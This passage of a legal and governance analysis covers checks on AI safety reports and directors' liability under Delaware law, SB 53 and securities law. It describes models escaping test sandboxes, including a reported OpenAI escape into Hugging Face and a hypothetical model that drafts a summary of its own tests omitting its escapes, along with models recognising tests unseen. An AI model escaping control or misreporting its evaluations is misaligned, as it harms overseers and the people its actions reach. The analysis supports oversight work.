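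### People reading transcripts

The simplest remedy is for people to read some of the transcripts. In the invented example, the AI grader passed 1,960 of the 2,000. If a person read 300 of the passed transcripts, chosen at random, and found them all honest, the grader would probably have missed fewer than about 20, so the true rate of dishonesty would probably be at most 3%. At ten minutes each, this would take 50 hours.

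Readers should label the transcripts before they see the grader's labels, because people tend to accept a machine's answer. They should also discuss their labels with each other. In the TASTE study, agreement between researchers rose from 53% to 68% after they discussed their differences and set aside the judgements they weren't confident about. Some of the original disagreements arose only because somebody had misread a proposal.

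Reading the records has limits too. Chen and colleagues' agents produced records so long that even an AI monitor had to read them in pieces. A reader also sees only what the model wrote, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

A developer can measure how well the whole process works by planting a fault, as the lift company could with its incident log. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth was the only team without access to the model's internals and training data. Its failure is also useful to a board, because outside reviewers often work under the same restriction.

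### Questions for the author of a safety report

A director with no technical training could put these questions to the person who signed the report:

- **Which steps did an AI model carry out, and was it ever the model under test?** The answer should cover the drafting of the report, which is easy to forget.
- **Who approved the changes that a model made to the test software, and could they explain them to me?** If the answer is another model, the director should ask who checked that one.
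- **How many of the dangerous cases did the grader catch?** An overall agreement rate doesn't answer this.
- **What was the result in the transcripts where the model did not recognise the test?** If nobody has worked it out, it should take an analyst an afternoon.
- **Which tests did you rerun, repair or drop in the last two weeks, and what were the scores before?** Reruns are often legitimate, but a team that reruns only the bad results will end up with good ones.
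- **Where did the outside reviewers disagree with you, and what couldn't they see?** Directors should read the reviewers' own words, not the company's summary of them.
- **When did you last give this process a model that you knew was faulty, and did it find the fault?** Without such a test, a clean report could mean that the model is safe or that the tests can't tell.

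## Could a frontier developer's directors be liable for a false safety claim?

Under Delaware law, directors who honestly approve a false safety claim would probably owe no damages, even if an AI model drafted the evidence and nobody checked it. They would be at real risk of liability if they had received a specific warning before approving the claim. Federal securities law can be stricter, because directors may have to pay for a false statement in a share offering even if they believed it. No court appears to have ruled on these questions in a case about an AI developer's safety claims.

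### The hypothetical

Larkfield is a hypothetical company that trains frontier models in California. It is incorporated in Delaware, has annual revenue of $2 billion and is publicly traded.

In May a frontier developer's staff run 400 trials of a new model inside a sealed test network. In three of them the model escapes and connects to outside computers. Staff have the same model draft the evaluation summary, which omits those three trials. The head of safety signs the summary without opening the trial records and presents it to the board, which has a safety committee that meets monthly. The directors ask two questions and approve the release.

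Larkfield then publishes this claim: "Testing found no attempt to escape. We believe the risk of losing control of the model is very low." In August a customer's copy of the model breaks into the computers of several hospitals. Larkfield pays $300 million to settle the resulting claims, and its shares fall by a third.

OpenAI has already had an incident like the one Larkfield's summary left out. In July 2026 it was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the test network's only link to the outside and reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools, because they reasoned that the test answers might be there. Hugging Face stopped the attack days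 before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

### The reporting-system claim

Larkfield's directors would almost certainly defeat a claim that they had no system for hearing about safety. Their committee met every month and received a written report on each evaluation. One report was badly wrong, but that alone doesn't show that they failed to try to stay informed.

If the committee instead hears about test results only when the head of safety chooses to raise them, Larkfield resembles Teligent, whose managers decided when to tell the board about failed drug inspections. McCormick let the claim in that case proceed, and an escape from a test network is at least as important to a company that sells only AI models as failed inspections were to Teligent.

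Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, goes further in a guest post on The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability. He calls any decision to deploy or build AI "a Caremark event". That seems too broad for a tool that drafts job adverts, and Meson reserves the strictest duty for systems that bear on a company's core business or legal compliance. Larkfield's drafting tool is one of those systems. A board that let it into the safety process without discussion would have a harder case to defend, but could probably still win.

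### The red-flags claim

The three trial records were on a server where any of Larkfield's test engineers could have opened them, but no warning reached the directors, so this claim would fail too.

Now suppose that on the night before the vote an engineer emails every director to say that the model left the test network in three trials and that the summary omits them. The directors approve the release without asking anyone about the email. This would be the strongest case against them, because the warning was specific and concerned the danger that later hurt the hospitals, and because they had good reason to think that Larkfield was about to publish something false.

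Larkfield's directors would be in a better position if they had asked the head of safety and been told that the engineer had misread the records. But similar assurances did not protect Boeing's directors after the first crash. Larkfield's directors could have settled the question by having someone else open one of the three records.

Minutes would matter a great deal at this point. *Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026) compares two ways of recording a board's discussion of AI risk. Minutes that record only that an executive gave an update and the board took no action don't protect anyone. If the minutes record directors questioning a testing backlog and asking for written answers within 30 days, they show that the directors were trying to oversee the risk.

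A warning about the drafting tool would help a shareholder's case less than the engineer's email would. Suppose internal auditors told the board in April that the tool had omitted six of the 50 results the auditors had planted in test evaluations, and managers promised to fix it. Zurn would probably call that a "yellow flag", because managers were working on the problem and the audit did not show what the next summary would omit. The claim would be stronger if the directors knew in May that managers had fixed nothing and were about to use the same tool to summarize an escape test.

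If the engineer had emailed only the head of safety, who signed the summary anyway, the head of safety could be liable as an officer, but the directors would not be. In the original story, the head of safety was careless, perhaps grossly so, but did not act in bad faith, so nobody would owe Larkfield anything under Delaware's oversight rules for its $300 million loss.

### The reliance defence

Section 141(e) protects directors who relied on the summary in good faith, because the head of safety presented it. That protection would weaken if a footer read, "Drafted by the model under evaluation. Trial records not reviewed." Including this disclosure is good practice, but directors who read it and asked no questions would struggle to argue that they had not relied on the summary blindly.

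Directors who are told that AI was used therefore face a slightly higher risk of liability than directors who are not, unless they act on the disclosure. The directors here could have asked for someone to read the records before the vote. Reading all 400 at ten minutes each would have taken about 67 hours.

### SB 53

Larkfield probably broke California's SB 53, even though its directors would not be liable under Delaware law. Under SB 53, a false claim about catastrophic risk, which includes the risk of a model escaping its developer's control and causing mass harm, is lawful only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable. The head of safety acted in good faith, but Larkfield would struggle to show that it was reasonable to let a model describe its own test and then check nothing.

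If the head of safety had opened 50 of the 400 records at random, the chance of missing all three escapes would have been about 67%. She or he would have had to open about 250 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A judge might well accept a check of 50 as reasonable, in which case the claim was lawful even though it was false.

SB 53 probably would not have required a report to the state about the escapes themselves. According to KQED, the law's reporting rule covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its models escaped. SB 53 may therefore have applied to Larkfield's three trials only through the published claim.

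Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the company pays them, not its directors.

### Securities fraud

Rule 10b-5, the main federal ban on securities fraud, covers material false statements that affect people buying or selling shares. Investors have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood caused their loss. In the original story, nobody at Larkfield knew about the escapes, so investors would have to argue that signing the summary without opening any records was reckless. Claims against the directors would be even harder to win, because the Supreme Court held in *Janus* (2011) that only the person or entity with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it, and the claim on the website was Larkfield's.

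A court would also treat the two sentences of the claim differently. "Testing found no attempt to escape" is a false statement of fact, while "We believe the risk of losing control of the model is very low" is an opinion that Larkfield honestly held. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in share-offering documents can still mislead if it omits important facts about its basis. The Court's example was a company that declares its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer, which is similar to declaring a model safe when nobody has opened the trial records.

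Coleman and colleagues advise companies to check every public claim about AI against the latest internal technical assessment before publishing it. That check would catch exaggeration by a marketing department, but Larkfield's claim would pass because the internal summary contained the same mistake.

Directors face much more risk if Larkfield repeats the claim in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes every director personally liable to buyers for a material misstatement in that document, without proof that anyone knew it was false. Directors can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal judge held outside directors liable because they had accepted what managers told them without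 checking it.

Asking two questions at a board meeting would probably not count as a reasonable investigation. Directors have a lighter burden if an outside expert made the statement and consented in writing to be named for it, so an outside evaluator's signed opinion could protect them in a way that a model's summary can't. Exculpation clauses don't apply to federal securities claims. In 2005, former WorldCom directors paid about $25 million of their own money to settle a case of this kind.

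### Do laws against false claims create a compliance duty?

A shareholder could argue that SB 53 turned false safety claims from a business risk into a legal risk, a distinction Delaware law recognizes. Larkfield's directors can still decide how much risk to accept, but since January 2026 they have not been free to let the company misrepresent that risk.

The best support for holding directors liable comes from a case that shareholders lost. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update that the software company SolarWinds sent to as many as 18,000 customers. Its directors had received no cybersecurity report for more than two years. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed the oversight claim, largely because the company had broken no binding law on cybersecurity and the official guidance was only advice. Frontier developers' safety frameworks were not binding either, but SB 53 now requires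 large developers to follow theirs. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with a coding model that the company rated as high-risk. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

SB 53 also makes it harder for directors to say they didn't know, because it requires quarterly reports to the board on staff disclosures, which could include a warning like the engineer's email.

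The main objection is that SB 53 regulates what developers say more than what they release. Larkfield could have disclosed that the model escaped in three of 400 trials and released it anyway. The release might have broken its framework, but if it didn't, it would have been lawful and the hospitals would have suffered the same attack. Directors could argue that the false claim cost Larkfield a $1 million penalty and that the $300 million loss came from a business decision. Zurn's test for a red flag, which requires a close connection to the harm, would favour them.

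A shareholder would answer that nobody at Larkfield would have dared to publish that sentence, and that if the summary had been accurate, the board would have delayed the release or customers would have kept the model away from their systems. This is plausible, but the shareholder would have to prove what people would have done with information they never had.

Judges may also worry that plaintiffs could turn any business failure into a compliance failure by finding a false statement the company made about it. Companies make public statements about nearly every risk they run, and federal law bans materially misleading statements. If one such statement were enough to show a compliance failure, the distinction between business risk and legal risk would disappear.

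Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* considers it plausible that some uses of AI would be the "extreme hypothetical" in which the SolarWinds judge could imagine liability for business risk alone. This reads a lot into a remark in a case the directors won. But the judge was imagining something worse than an ordinary commercial loss, and frontier developers publicly warn of such outcomes.

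The argument from SB 53 probably works for the accuracy of safety claims, because a board with no way to learn whether those claims are true would be ignoring a central compliance risk. The argument probably doesn't work for the safety risks those claims describe, as long as the company describes them honestly and follows its framework. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on the argument.

### What the company's form changes

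If Larkfield were a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are, its directors would have to weigh profit, the company's stated public purpose, and the interests of people it materially affects. Anthropic's stated purpose, for example, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

The hospitals could not sue the directors for neglecting that purpose, because the statute gives the public no right to enforce it. Only shareholders can sue, and they must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Under the statute, directors with no conflict of interest don't act in bad faith merely by striking the balance badly, unless the charter provides otherwise, so their exculpation clause would usually cover the mistake. The form does more to permit directors to delay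 a release than to require it.

An ordinary oversight claim has no such threshold, so a shareholder with a single Anthropic share could bring one. But Delaware generally requires the shareholder to have owned stock when the misconduct happened. Investors who first bought shares in Anthropic's November 2026 offering would struggle to sue over its earlier decisions, though they could challenge the registration statement under section 11.

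Other investors can't replace OpenAI's directors, because the foundation appoints them. Few of these investors own enough shares to enforce the public purpose without the foundation's help. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are more credible enforcers. If Larkfield had signed the same agreement with California that OpenAI did, which keeps profit out of safety decisions, an email showing that its directors approved the release to meet a sales target would be evidence of a breach.

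Shareholders would find it hardest to sue directors at SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies, and others with at least 500 shareholders that opt in, set a minimum stake of up to 3% of the shares for anyone bringing a derivative suit. The February deal reportedly valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, so a 3% stake would be worth $37.5 billion.

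For companies under the same law, Texas also presumes that directors acted properly unless a shareholder proves fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. If Larkfield were such a company, a shareholder with enough stock could still use the engineer's email as evidence. Directors who read it and then approved a false public claim might have knowingly violated SB 53. Texas's limits don't affect federal securities claims or suits by California's attorney general.

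### The lawsuits so far

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute that bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves among the challenged practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance.

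The nonprofits don't have to prove that anyone lied or that any director acted in bad faith. But private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting resources to oppose the practice. The nonprofits would also have to persuade a judge to halt an industry largely because of harm that hasn't happened yet. Law360 covered the idea in September under the headline "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say".

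Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies. The complaint quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and cites Anthropic's registration statement, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such a warning protects directors under section 11, because investors can't say the company hid the risk, but it also helps anyone trying to prove that the company knew about the danger.

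If the nonprofits won, the dispute over SB 53 would matter less, because a court would have declared some development unlawful and Delaware directors who knowingly let it continue would be choosing to break the law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's foundation and operating company four days later, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). His case is much closer to the Larkfield story. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control, but broke its own policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

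Bonta has not named any director as a defendant. But OpenAI's directors now know that a regulator says the company's safety assurances were misleading. If the directors do nothing about it, a shareholder could later cite his complaint as a red flag.

In June, Florida sued both OpenAI and Altman, who is its chief executive and a director. The lawsuit asks the court to stop the company misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center. In September, Florida also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reported in November that the request was still pending. After that request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Its directors could cite the pause as evidence of a response.

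Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their filings contain long identical passages.

No shareholder appears to have brought a derivative suit over the safety of a frontier model. The closest is a November suit against the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that the suit accuses them of ignoring signs that the company was misleading the public and illegally training models on creative works, images and voiceprints. This is an easier kind of oversight claim than one about safety, because copyright and biometric privacy are matters of law rather than business judgment.

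| Suit | Defendants | What the plaintiffs must prove | Must a director have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | Five developers | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice that cost the nonprofits money or property | No |
| California, November 2026 | OpenAI's foundation and operating company | A practice that was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public, or a public nuisance | No |
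| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI and Altman | Unfair or deceptive conduct, a public nuisance, or a breach of the duty of care to consumers | No, though Altman's own part in the conduct matters |
| Eight other states, October 2026 | OpenAI | Breaches of each state's own laws, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users | No |
| Alphabet shareholder, November 2026 | Alphabet's directors | Warnings of illegality that reached the directors, bad faith in ignoring them, and that asking the board to sue would be futile | Yes |
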